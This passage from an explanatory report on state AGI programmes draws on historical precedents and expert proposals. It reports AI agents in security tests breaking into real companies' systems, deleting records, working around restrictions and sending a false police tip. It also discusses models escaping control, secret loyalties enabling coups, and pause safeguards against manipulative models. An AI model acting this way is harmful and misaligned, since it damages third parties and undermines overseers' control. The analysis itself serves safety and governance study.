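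The executive summary of DARPA's plan argues from the needs of American defence and the economy, and doesn't mention Japan. Japan's influence was probably greater than the summary suggests, but smaller than the debates in Congress suggest.

Roland and Shiman give three other causes: Kahn's belief that the technology was ready, Ronald Reagan's increase in defence spending, and the working relationship between Kahn and Cooper. They think it is futile to guess whether the programme would have happened if one of the four causes had been missing. But Kahn tied the size of his request to Japanese spending, and Japan was the most effective argument in Congress. The announcement therefore probably made the programme larger and easier to approve, even if DARPA would have started something similar without it.

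### Companies, Britain and Europe

Private companies reacted too. Michael Dertouzos, who directed a computer laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began calling company presidents to warn them about Japan. Partly as a result, 18 industry leaders met in Florida in early 1982 and formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). In 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law to make such cooperation easier. A state's declared aim can lead foreign firms, as well as foreign governments, to speed up their own work.

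*Project START*, an article from the Association for Computing Machinery, describes MCC, Britain's Alvey programme and Europe's ESPRIT programme as responses to the Japanese challenge. The description fits Alvey well, since a British delegation attended the Tokyo conference where Japan presented its plan, and a committee chaired by John Alvey of British Telecom recommended a national programme the following year. The government and industry committed about £350 million over five years.

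ESPRIT's origins predate the Tokyo conference. Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, was already bringing together Europe's largest electronics companies because he feared American and Japanese competition. Japan's announcement strengthened his case.

All these responses were attempts to keep up in research and industry. Japan was an American ally with no nuclear weapons, so nobody had reason to fear that it would use its computers to conquer them. A similar announcement by China or the United States today might provoke a much more dangerous response.

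How other countries react also seems to depend on how believable the goal is. Russia's 2019 strategy discussed creating "strong" AI, and no other country started a crash programme in response. Japan's plan caused alarm because Japanese companies had recently beaten American ones in fields that Americans had thought were safe.

### What happened when the goals were missed

Strategic Computing also failed to produce machine intelligence. DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant before either met the plan's goals. The battle management project worked better and gave the navy two useful planning systems. The speech recognition and language programs met or exceeded their targets. DARPA never managed to combine the components into the general reasoning system that Kahn had wanted.

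In a 1984 review for the Pentagon, when the programme was already under way, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, president of the research company MITRE, doubted that AI was ready. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems nobody could yet solve. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, agrees that many of the programme's goals were premature.

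By the late 1980s DARPA's managers could see that Strategic Computing would miss its main goal, machine intelligence. They moved the programme's money and people towards high-performance computing rather than ask Congress to end it, and made "grand challenges" in scientific calculation the new goal. The programme ended in June 1993 with almost no public notice, and Congress never demanded a full account of what the $1 billion had bought.

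Japan also moved on to another programme, Real World Computing. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven was struck by similarities between the new programme's documents and the original Fifth Generation plan. He thought the planning had been the most valuable part of the project, because it brought experts together and gave Japanese industry a shared view of the future.

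The American programme continued under another name after its managers gave up on machine intelligence, one of its original justifications. Its director had never believed in another, the Japanese threat. Continuing the work may still have been worthwhile, since faster computers were useful. But the programme's survival suggests that a government might keep paying for an AGI programme after the original reasons for it no longer held, especially if it produced other things that people wanted.

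### The Manhattan Project after Germany fell behind

The Manhattan Project is a harder test of whether programmes continue after the reasons for them have gone, because its stakes were much higher. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs. The letter noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Many of the scientists who later joined the project were refugees from Europe who feared what Hitler would do with such a weapon.

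In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers belonging to the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no atomic bomb and wasn't close to building one. Some officials suspected a trick, so the mission kept looking. In April 1945 it reached the Germans' last experimental reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction. Germany surrendered in May, and the United States tested its first bomb in July.

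Joseph Rotblat, who left at the end of 1944, is the only scientist known to have quit the project because the danger from Germany had passed. He later recalled that colleagues had stayed because they were curious about the science, thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, or feared for their careers.

The project already had another reason to continue when its original purpose disappeared. American planners had discussed a Japanese target as early as 1943, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. Some leaders were also thinking about power over the Soviet Union after the war.

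The project's cost also put pressure on officials to finish it. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior official, warned Roosevelt that the cost was approaching $2 billion and that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. An AGI programme could face the same pressure. If a government started one because it thought China was racing to build AGI, and then learned that China wasn't, officials would still have a half-built system, a large bill to justify and many other uses for AGI.

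Secrecy didn't stop a rival from reacting, either. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb and urged Stalin to start a Soviet project. Spies supplied much more information, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A sudden silence from leading AI researchers could alarm a foreign government in the same way, so hiding an AGI programme might provoke rivals as much as announcing it.

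### Safety inside the project

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. If the bomb made the air hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and heat the surrounding air, spreading the reaction across the world. Hans Bethe calculated that this was almost certainly impossible because the hot air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it.

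The scientists checked the question again before the 1945 test. Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after Hiroshima. They concluded that a runaway reaction was very unlikely but wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

It is encouraging that people in a wartime race took a remote risk of global catastrophe seriously and tried to rule it out. But a small group made the judgement in secret, on behalf of everyone on Earth. They also had established physics, whereas AI researchers have no comparable theory for calculating whether a new system will stay under control.

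A correct answer on one question doesn't show that such calculations are reliable. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo released about two and a half times as much energy as its designers expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute little to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

Secrecy also caused more ordinary dangers. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, later said that staff at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge didn't know enough about the bomb to store their material safely. They knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that a much smaller amount could start a chain reaction in water, which slows neutrons down. Los Alamos had to get permission to tell them.

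Strategic Computing published its plan, so outsiders could object to it. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of researchers worried about nuclear war, argued that the programme would produce "killer robots" and leave life-and-death decisions to unreliable machines. According to the plan itself, defence against nuclear missiles would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems. The criticism changed little, and according to Roland and Shiman it made the programme more credible inside the Pentagon. Openness lets critics look for dangers, but their criticism also needs someone with authority who is willing to listen.

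### When a crash programme makes sense

Money can speed up a project only when people know what to spend it on. Levin and Maas call the stage when they know this the "runway" in their 2020 conference paper *Roadmap to a Roadmap*. Until a project reaches the runway, progress depends on ideas nobody has had yet. Researchers then have a list of problems that large teams can solve separately, and a government can shorten the work by paying for many teams at once.

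By 1942 physicists knew that to build an atomic bomb they had to separate or produce the right material and then bring enough of it together fast enough. Levin and Maas argue that in 1932 even 40% of American economic output probably wouldn't have produced a bomb within three years, because the basic science was missing. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of output at its peak, and the same share in 2020 would have been around $80 billion a year.

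"Roadmap to a Roadmap" suggests several signs that AGI has reached its "runway", the stage at which a large state project could greatly shorten the time needed to build it. Researchers would have a clear list of remaining problems and several ways round each likely obstacle. They could estimate how much performance improves with more computing power or data. Experiments would give quick results, and progress would depend more on equipment than on rare insights. Outsiders could also watch for laboratories that suddenly sought far more money, or governments that became more secretive about AI.

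Levin and Maas think DARPA misjudged its position in 1983, when it began the Strategic Computing programme before the field knew enough for an intensive effort to succeed. The comparison is useful, but the programme cost only about $100 million a year, which was roughly 1/200 of the Manhattan Project's peak spending relative to the economy. Its failure shows that the science wasn't ready then, but not what a much larger effort would do now.

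Levin and Maas also expect governments to fall suddenly into a prisoner's dilemma once the runway appears, because each will assume that its rival can see it too. A government's restraint while AGI looks distant is therefore poor evidence that it will hold back later. They want researchers to publish measures of how close the runway is, so that governments aren't guessing in private. A government could also use these measures to decide when to start racing, but Levin and Maas think the benefit outweighs this danger.

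### Where the comparison with AGI fails

Firms now lead AGI research, which is the biggest difference from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 no company could have built an atomic bomb and sold it to the public, so the government had to pay for the work and could have ended it. If a government cancelled an AGI project today, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would carry on. The Manhattan Project is therefore a poor guide to how much faster a state could get AGI and whether it could stop the work.

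Levin and Maas assumed in 2020 that an effort on this scale would be beyond private companies. No AI laboratory then had even a few billion dollars a year, which they took as evidence that AGI wasn't yet within reach. The $500 billion planned for Stargate would cover about six years of spending at the annual rate they estimated for the Manhattan Project. By their test, companies now behave as if AGI is within reach. But the test has become less reliable, because a data centre can earn money from chatbots and coding agents even if AGI never comes.

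AGI is also a less clearly defined goal than a bomb. A test can show whether a bomb works, but people disagree about whether existing systems already count as AGI. Without an agreed endpoint, officials could declare success early or keep changing the goal, as DARPA did when it replaced machine intelligence with faster computing. An AGI might also resist its builders, which a bomb could not do.

Matt Chessen of RAND and Craig Martell, a former head of AI at the Pentagon, object to the comparison for another reason. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they argue that a secret military project for a single weapon is the wrong model for a technology with thousands of uses. They think such a project would make the public distrust AI and could start a militarised race with China. They would prefer a public, civilian-led programme that is useful to the whole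 economy, like the Apollo programme that put people on the Moon.

Apollo was more open, but it was also a race. Roland and Shiman describe it as a Cold War contest for prestige that its supporters sold as exploration. Chessen and Martell still want the United States to lead the world in AGI, so their version of Apollo might not reassure Chinese leaders much. Its main advantages would be within the United States, where outsiders could see more of the work and more people would share the benefits.

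### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Union began the Human Brain Project, a civilian programme with an openly ambitious goal. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter attacking the project's narrow approach and its management. Mediators recommended changes, and Markram lost control of the project. By the time it ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million and produced detailed brain atlases and shared computing tools, but it had not simulated a human brain.

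The United States announced its own brain research programme in the same year, but American scientists had begun planning it in 2011, so it wasn't simply a reaction. Nobody treated the European project as a military threat. Its civilian purpose probably helped, as did widespread doubt that it would succeed. Working in public also had an advantage, since outside experts used the open letter to force a change of course that would have been much harder in a secret programme.

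### What a few cases can establish

These programmes are a biased sample because people remember them for being large and dramatic. To find out how often an announcement provokes rivals, historians would have to include the many ambitious plans that foreign governments ignored. They would also have to separate the effect of the announcement from the effects of everything else that worried a rival, such as Japan's success in selling cars.

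A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. Flyorov's letter to Stalin shows that secrecy doesn't always prevent a race, and Rotblat's resignation shows that not everyone stays with a project when its purpose changes. But neither gives a probability that could be applied to AGI.

History is also useful for choosing what to investigate. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues on a 2018 meeting of AI safety researchers, calls nuclear coordination an "imperfect precedent" and recommends studying how willing people are to work on dangerous projects and whether anyone can intervene effectively in a crisis. For a state AGI programme, one could ask in advance who would review the original reason for it and what evidence would make them stop it.

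The best evidence about motives often becomes public years later. Cooper's admission that he had exaggerated the Japanese threat appeared in a history published almost 20 years after Congress approved his programme.

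## What systems in use show about general and narrow AI

Neither Japan nor DARPA got the reasoning machine it wanted, so their programmes can't show whether such a machine is more dangerous than a specialised one. Current AI systems are better evidence, and they can help test a claim that would suit many governments, which is that a state can avoid the risks of AGI research by funding only applications, such as new medicines or safer reactors.

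### Aguirre's case for tools

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes the best case for this claim in the essay *Keep the Future Human*. Its *Executive summary* (2025) treats AGI as the overlap of three properties: autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). A full AGI would have all three at or above the level of the most capable people, and Aguirre thinks nobody could control it. He calls systems that stop short of this "Tool AI", and thinks people can control them if they are designed carefully.

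Aguirre's chapter *Engineering the future* (2025) gives examples of systems that each lack something they would need to escape human control. A bot that bids in auctions acts on its own but does only one thing. AlphaGo plays better than any human, but only at Go. A small language model can discuss almost anything, though not very well. A narrow agent can't make plans outside its field, and a brilliant system that only answers questions doesn't act on its answers.

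Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and Aguirre expects them to need "major efforts to manage". Tools can be dangerous in the way a chainsaw is, but AGI would be more like a pet tiger. The dangers Aguirre accepts from tools include help with making chemical weapons, machines that impersonate people, and content designed to be addictive, which Aguirre calls "risks we can govern".

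This doesn't support a policy of only funding applications, because Aguirre also wants legal caps on computing power for AI and strict liability for developers whose systems combine all three properties. A government that paid for medical tools without setting such limits would leave companies free to build AGI. In early 2025, Aguirre called tools "probably manageable" only while they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of the time, and companies now sell much more powerful systems.

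Another difficulty is that autonomy is easy to add. A developer can connect a model that answers questions to a program that lets it run software, look at the result and try again. A state might fund a general model to advise doctors and find a year later that its contractor is selling the same model as an agent.

### Services that add up

General capability may not need a single general system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translating a text or designing a machine part. One of these services can be to develop new ones. A collection that could produce any service people asked for would be about as capable as an AGI, although no single service in it would be an AGI.

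Drexler thinks this is a safer route to advanced AI. A translation service could translate better than any human and use extensive knowledge of the world, while having no goal beyond a good translation. People would choose each service's purpose and could use some services to check others. But Drexler also expects "ample risks". Criminals could use the services, and developers could use them to build dangerous AGI agents more easily.

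Suppose a health ministry pays for four services: one reads research papers, one proposes drug compounds, one writes laboratory software and one schedules experiments. Each is a tool in Aguirre's sense. If the ministry connects them and lets a fifth service choose what to try next, it has a system that does research with little human help, though no official decided to build one.

Aguirre accepts combined systems too, as long as people can monitor how the parts work together and no part comes close to AGI. The two disagree more about what developers will want. Drexler argues that AGI agents offer "no compelling value" once services can do the same work, while Aguirre thinks that companies want AGI so they can replace workers and that governments have to stop them.

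So far Aguirre has been closer to the truth. The leading companies trained general models, adapted them to many jobs and then sold them as agents, rather than assembling general capability from narrow parts. State programmes for applications, such as the Genesis Mission, now work with those companies too.

### Hacking skills from general training

A general model can also pick up skills that its buyer doesn't want. The best recent measurement comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made the model by giving an earlier one, Kimi K3, much more training across "hundreds of downstream domains", including coding and financial research.

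Moonshot found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was also getting better at attacking computer systems. The company planned to let anyone download the model, so it removed material related to cyberattacks from the extra training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%.

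The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3 remained, most likely because Moonshot kept the ordinary coding tasks. A model that gets better at finding and fixing mistakes in software also learns much of what an attacker needs to know.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the skill to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. Maier still concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose. That may be true of the company's intentions, but some of the exercises did teach security skills. The cuts also couldn't remove what the model had already learned as Kimi K3, and they may have missed some relevant material, so a more thorough effort might have achieved more.

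Safeguards are a weak substitute for removing a dangerous skill from a model. When the British and American governments' AI testing bodies examined Kimi K3 in July, they found it well behind the best American models at cyberattack tasks, but its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting them (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Users can also strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and the developer can't recall their copies.

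A hospital that used Kimi K3.1 Pro only to summarise patient records would therefore have a capable hacking tool on its computers. China's plan to spread AI agents through the economy could put general models like this one in many workplaces, even if no official mentions AGI.

### Agents that went outside their bounds

Several companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic found a fourth incident soon afterwards. In August, CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* reported that a Meta model had hacked another organisation.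 In September, Google confirmed a similar breach, covered in The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Anthropic describes its four cases in a longer assessment. One model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database. Another treated a real company as the fictional target of its exercise, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. A third broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. The fourth broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

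All four models were general-purpose, and in each run they worked for about 10 to 34 hours without a person directing them. Their assignment was narrow, though. They had to find a piece of hidden information in a practice exercise. The harm came from the many other things the models could do to find it. An equally persistent program that could only search files would have failed and stopped.

These incidents are weaker evidence of a system pursuing its own goals. Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated with other agents, pursued any goal beyond completing the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake made this false. They were also running without the safeguards Anthropic puts in its products. The company searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found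 no other case as severe.

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models were partly at fault, because they had dismissed evidence that the targets were real and had been reckless in trying to finish the task. This is a failure of alignment, though a less dramatic one than power-seeking.

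More capable models don't necessarily behave worse. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%. Results from a simulation may not predict what the models would do on the open internet.

The problem also occurs outside hacking exercises. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In one case, a model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police system marked it as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. Most of the models worked around a restriction when they should have stopped.

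A state could make such failures more likely even if it never aimed at AGI. A cyber command that wanted AI for attacking foreign networks would deliberately run it without the usual safeguards. Speakers at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting warned that loss of control becomes more dangerous when systems run on computers that outsiders can't easily audit. Any classified network fits that description. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records and then told the public, but a military agency that found similar incidents might keep them secret.

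### Narrow tools in biology and war

Specialised systems carry their own dangers, and some of the most serious are in biology. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) used AI models trained on DNA to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of the roughly 300 designs they tested, 16 produced working viruses. Such viruses could treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure, but a similar tool for designing viruses that infect humans could help someone start a pandemic.

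The developers of these models had left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data. They reported that the newer model, Evo 2, did poorly on tasks involving those viruses. Leaving out this data seems to have worked better than Moonshot's cuts, probably because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming more than human viruses overlap with the rest of the data. This somewhat supports Aguirre's view that narrow systems are easier to control. But the protection is limited, because Evo 2 is free to download and a skilled user could train it further on the missing data.

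Many other biological tools are just as easy to get. *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, put 13 of 57 leading tools in its highest risk category, and most of those 13 were fully open. These tools can be dangerous without being able to hold a conversation or plan a day's work.

Companies that make DNA to order provide one defence by checking orders for dangerous sequences. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign known toxins and other harmful proteins, and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it's unclear how many would have been harmful.

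Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting thought the main biological danger would come from AI speeding up research in general, more than from any one specialised tool. A design tool is of little use to someone who doesn't know which design to ask for or how to work in a laboratory, and a general model could help with both. Aguirre's institute co-organised and funded the meeting, so the participants' view isn't independent support for Aguirre's argument, but it does suggest the worst case is someone using a general model and a narrow tool together.

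Military targeting shows that a narrow system can do harm even when it works roughly as designed. In 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers told the magazine they had sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts checked targets independently.

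*As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise about tech's role in who lives and who dies* (2025), an Associated Press article, describes a similar weakness. An Israeli intelligence officer described files on several possible militants in which the only evidence was a spreadsheet titled "finals", which listed about 1,000 students taking school exams. The officer caught the mistake, but a colleague in a hurry might not have. The army also used general commercial models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, then compared the results with its own targeting systems, so even this "narrow" use depended partly on general AI.

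In Ukraine, narrow AI helps drones keep flying towards a target after the enemy has jammed the pilot's signal. Bondar (2025), writing for the think tank CSIS, estimated that this could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. A drone doesn't need to understand the world to do this, and it would be no safer if the government that bought it had renounced AGI.

Errors like these can kill many people, but they would probably cause a global catastrophe only by starting or widening a war between major powers. The Federation of American Scientists' summary of January 2026 describes one way this could happen, in which armies give AI a larger part in their decisions and leave people less time to check it. A single error in a crisis between nuclear powers could do more harm than all the errors made in a local war by a targeting program that is wrong one time in ten.

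### AI that does AI research

Among current projects, the effort to automate AI research comes closest to an explicit attempt to build AGI. It could lead to the self-improving AI that Tegmark warned about. Drexler argues that automated research doesn't need an AGI agent, since specialised services could write code, run experiments and analyse results. A government could therefore fund it as another application of AI.

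*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that delivers models to users. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

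By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that AI was writing most of the company's production code, but that it saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its latest model scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

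These findings can both be right, because OpenAI counted finished tasks and Google DeepMind measured how quickly its models improved. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1/(1 − 0.46), or about 1.9, times as fast. But researchers presumably give agents the tasks that agents do well. If those tasks made up half of the work and agents finished 46% of them, agents would do 23% of the total, and research would go about 1.3 times as fast. The speedup would be smaller still if researchers had to wait for experiments to finish or for computing power.

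Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, later called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). This seems to conflict with the October report, but the situation may have changed since then. AI help may also have mattered a great deal without speeding up progress, if it kept progress steady while the remaining problems got harder. Or Kavukcuoglu, speaking in an interview, may have been less careful than the company's researchers. The October report deserves more weight because it gave figures.

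AI is doing a growing share of AI research, but there is no good evidence yet of the runaway improvement that Aguirre fears. If runaway improvement began, it would leave less time for safety work, whether a state or a company was responsible and whatever its stated goal.

A government that did aim at AGI could probably speed this up by paying for it. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a state laboratory with 1,000 researchers would spend about $600 million a year, which is a lot for a university but not for a defence ministry. A government could also pay for the same agents to study alignment, in which case its choice of research topic would matter more than whether it had declared AGI its goal.

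### Risks that need generality and risks that don't

A system's generality matters most for the risks that people will lose control of it or that it will develop skills nobody asked for. With weapons, how a system is used matters most, since a narrow system can be as deadly as a general one. A rival government's alarm doesn't depend on either factor, because it can start a crash programme or attack a data centre over a system that doesn't exist.

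| Risk | Does it need a general system? | What else does it depend on? | Would funding only applications avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous skills that nobody wanted | Mostly | Training data, and who can get the model | Only if the applications use narrow models |
| Agents that go outside their task | Mostly | Access to outside systems, and safeguards | Only if the applications use narrow models |
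| Misuse of biological design tools | No, though a general model can help a novice | Users' intentions, and screening of DNA orders | No |
| Wrong or hasty military strikes | No | How much time people have to check | No, if the applications include military ones |
| Runaway AI research | Not in theory, but companies use general models for it | Computing power, and people's remaining share of the work | No, if AI research counts as an application |
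| Alarm in a rival country | No | What the rival believes | Partly, if the rival believes the stated aim |

The first two rows are less certain than they look. The models that broke into other companies' systems were among the most capable as well as the most general, so nobody can say exactly how much capability and generality each contributed. Researchers could find out more by testing general models of different strengths and specialised hacking programs on the same exercise, on an isolated network.

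For a government that wants to avoid these two risks, a contract's technical terms matter more than its title. The government could require a model trained only for the job, or limit what a general model can access and how long it can act before a person checks its work. Narrow models will often perform worse or cost more, since adapting a general model is cheap, so officials would sometimes have to pay extra for a system with fewer abilities.

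## What experts say about a state-run AGI project

Some researchers have asked experts how to make a state AGI project safe, and others have compared one national project with several competing firms. Surveys reach many more people, but they have mostly asked about AGI in general rather than about who should build it.

### Seven safety features for an American project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the US government has brought AGI development into one project under its direct control. The government might not have to nationalise any company to do this. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the supply of essential materials and make firms accept defence contracts, although how far those powers go in practice is disputed.

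The study proposes seven safety features, based partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. It doesn't name the interviewees or report how many there were or how many supported each feature. The list is therefore better evidence of what one informed researcher would recommend than of what experts agree on. The study also takes no position on whether centralising AGI development would be wise.

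| Safety feature | Failure it should prevent | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Leaders hear about a danger too late | Regular reports, an emergency channel, and protection for whistleblowers |
| Pause protocols | Work continues after staff notice a danger | Technical staff can stop a training run, and each new stage needs evidence of safety |
| Board oversight | The people in charge can't judge whether a model is safe, or ignore those who can | Civilian technical experts have legal power to block training or use of a model |
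| Audit and risk monitoring | Safety methods only appear to work, or managers play down the risk | A specialist inspector, and a separate team that estimates the chance of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | The project overestimates a rival, or has no plan for a crisis | Independent intelligence on rivals, and detailed crisis plans |
| Verification project | Countries want to slow down but can't check on each other | Research on monitoring, including chips with built-in limits |
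| Automated research plan | AI systems do research faster than people can oversee it | Limits on AI's authority and on how much it speeds up the work |

The rules for pausing resemble Toyota's practice of letting anyone on the production line pull a cable to stop it. A junior researcher who thought a model was trying to escape could have its training stopped at once by asking one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, so it couldn't talk them out of stopping. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would decide whether to resume. A saboteur could abuse the power to stop training, so Hastings-Woodhouse also considers letting staff only request a pause. That would reduce the risk of sabotage but would be more dangerous if people could lose control of a model within minutes.

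Training would also pause at planned checkpoints, such as before the project used a new model internally or gave it access to more systems. To continue, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe for a particular use. More than a simple majority of the board would have to accept it.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give technical experts binding votes on the AGI board. The board would have much more power than the four physicists who advised on the use of the atomic bomb in 1945. They advised the Interim Committee, which counselled the president on nuclear matters, but they weren't full members and their advice wasn't binding. One model for the AGI board is the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three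 can belong to the same party. Similar rules would make it harder, though not impossible, for a president to fill the AGI board with people who always said yes.

The people who track China's progress would work separately from the people building AGI, who could otherwise exaggerate the threat to justify going faster, much as DARPA's director did with Japan in the 1980s. The geopolitics staff would prepare for an American pause, a threat of war, Chinese AGI, theft of the model, and a coup by people inside the project.

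The verification work could be more open than the rest, because ways of monitoring computer chips reveal little about how to build AGI. Rivals have worked together on this kind of research before, as in 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union tested methods for checking compliance with a nuclear test treaty.

These features would slow a state project. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so following the rules would effectively delay AGI. Automated research would need limits too. If AI made development 30 times faster, people might have to spend 30 times as many hours checking it. A government that started the project to make sure it beat China would have a strong reason to weaken these rules, and the study can't show that the government would keep them.

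### One project or several

One argument for a single project is that a government could set one standard for when to pause, and no American competitor could gain by ignoring it. Private companies have already loosened their pause pledges because of competition. A government could also provide better security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep a determined state from stealing their models.

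*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers whether these advantages would last. One project would probably reduce racing within the West, as the models of AGI races suggest. But the reduction might be small, because teams within the project could still compete, and regulation could slow private companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because it gives companies reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

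Having fewer projects may reduce the risk of losing control of AI by less than a simple calculation implies, because the projects' risks wouldn't be independent. If they were, and each of five projects had a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. But all five might succeed if alignment turned out to be easy, and even a single project would probably fail if it were very hard.

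Combining the computing power of several companies could give the United States a bigger lead over China and therefore more time to pause. But China might respond by centralising its own work, and might do so more efficiently. Bureaucracy and a lack of competition could also slow the American project.

The effect on security is also uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them. But it would be a more valuable target, so attackers would try harder and start earlier. Forethought thinks centralising is more likely to keep AI from weaker groups, such as terrorists, than from China, which has the skill and the motive to steal it.

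A single project would almost certainly concentrate power. Outsiders would have less access to advanced AI, and fewer independent experts could expose wrongdoing. Someone could also more easily make the AI secretly loyal to a particular leader, which could help that leader carry out a coup. Secrecy would make all of this harder to detect.

The government could limit the danger by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. It could also ban the project from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies. Forethought doubts that such rules would be as reliable as real competition. A company shares its technology with customers because it needs their money, but a state project would share it only while the policy lasted.

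Forethought concludes that centralising AGI development is probably harmful overall, mainly because it concentrates power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. The argument about power is more convincing than the ones about racing and security because it depends less on guesses about how China would respond. Hastings-Woodhouse's study only partly answers it. The study proposes a plan in case of an internal coup and limits the board to questions of technical safety, but does not try to solve the wider problem of concentrated power.

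Several governments could instead share control. In the Forethought note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill tentatively supports an international project. A Forethought podcast discusses one possible model, the satellite organisation Intelsat. Following that model would mean treating AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon. Sharing control would make it harder for one president to misuse the AI. But if the United States led the project and China stayed outside, Chinese leaders might find it just as threatening as a purely American one.

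### How a national project could fail

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a more aggressive American project that races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. They list seven ways it could fail:

- China overtakes the United States.
- Dangerous AI spreads to terrorists or hostile states.
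- The race leads to war or sabotage.
- Computing power or known methods prove inadequate.
- The AI is misaligned.
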